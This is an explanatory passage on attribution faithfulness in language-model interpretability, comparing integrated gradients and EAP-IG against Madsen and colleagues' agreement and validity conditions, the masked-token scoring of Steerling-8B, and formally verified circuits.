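In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effects of a chosen set of interventions within a stated tolerance. The second, validity, requires that training prepared the model for the altered states that define the attribution.

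They argue that gradient methods, including IG, fail on agreement because gradients measure sensitivity to tiny changes, while people usually want to know the effect of removing something. This argument fits the plain gradient better than IG, whose scores add up to the effect of a large change. But IG can still fail for individual components, as it does for the redundant pair.

A separate problem is that interpolation may give the model invalid inputs or activations. Halfway along EAP-IG's path, one embedding is the average of "John" and "Sally", which no text contains. The other version inserts blended activations into a hidden layer. Ordinary training doesn't deliberately prepare a model for either, so neither version would meet the validity condition. For edits to hidden concepts, Madsen and colleagues accept values within the range observed in training. Each number in a blended activation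 lies between two observed values, but the combination may never occur.

If this condition fails, the model's response to the unfamiliar points on the path may be an accident of training, as with the hand-built molecule detectors that behaved differently when atoms were only partly present. The score may still be right, since EAP-IG's circuits often reproduce a model's behaviour even though the path includes such points.

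Madsen and colleagues built the condition into a language model, Steerling-8B, which is trained to fill in masked words. To score a word, they replace it with the mask and measure how much the output's logit changes. Masks appear throughout the model's training, and the method needs no interpolation. Applying the same idea to EAP-IG would mean training a model on blended embeddings or activations.

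*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead looks for circuits that provably stay faithful across a continuous range of inputs, whatever activations the rest of the network takes. If the range includes the blended prompts, the guarantee covers them without any special training.
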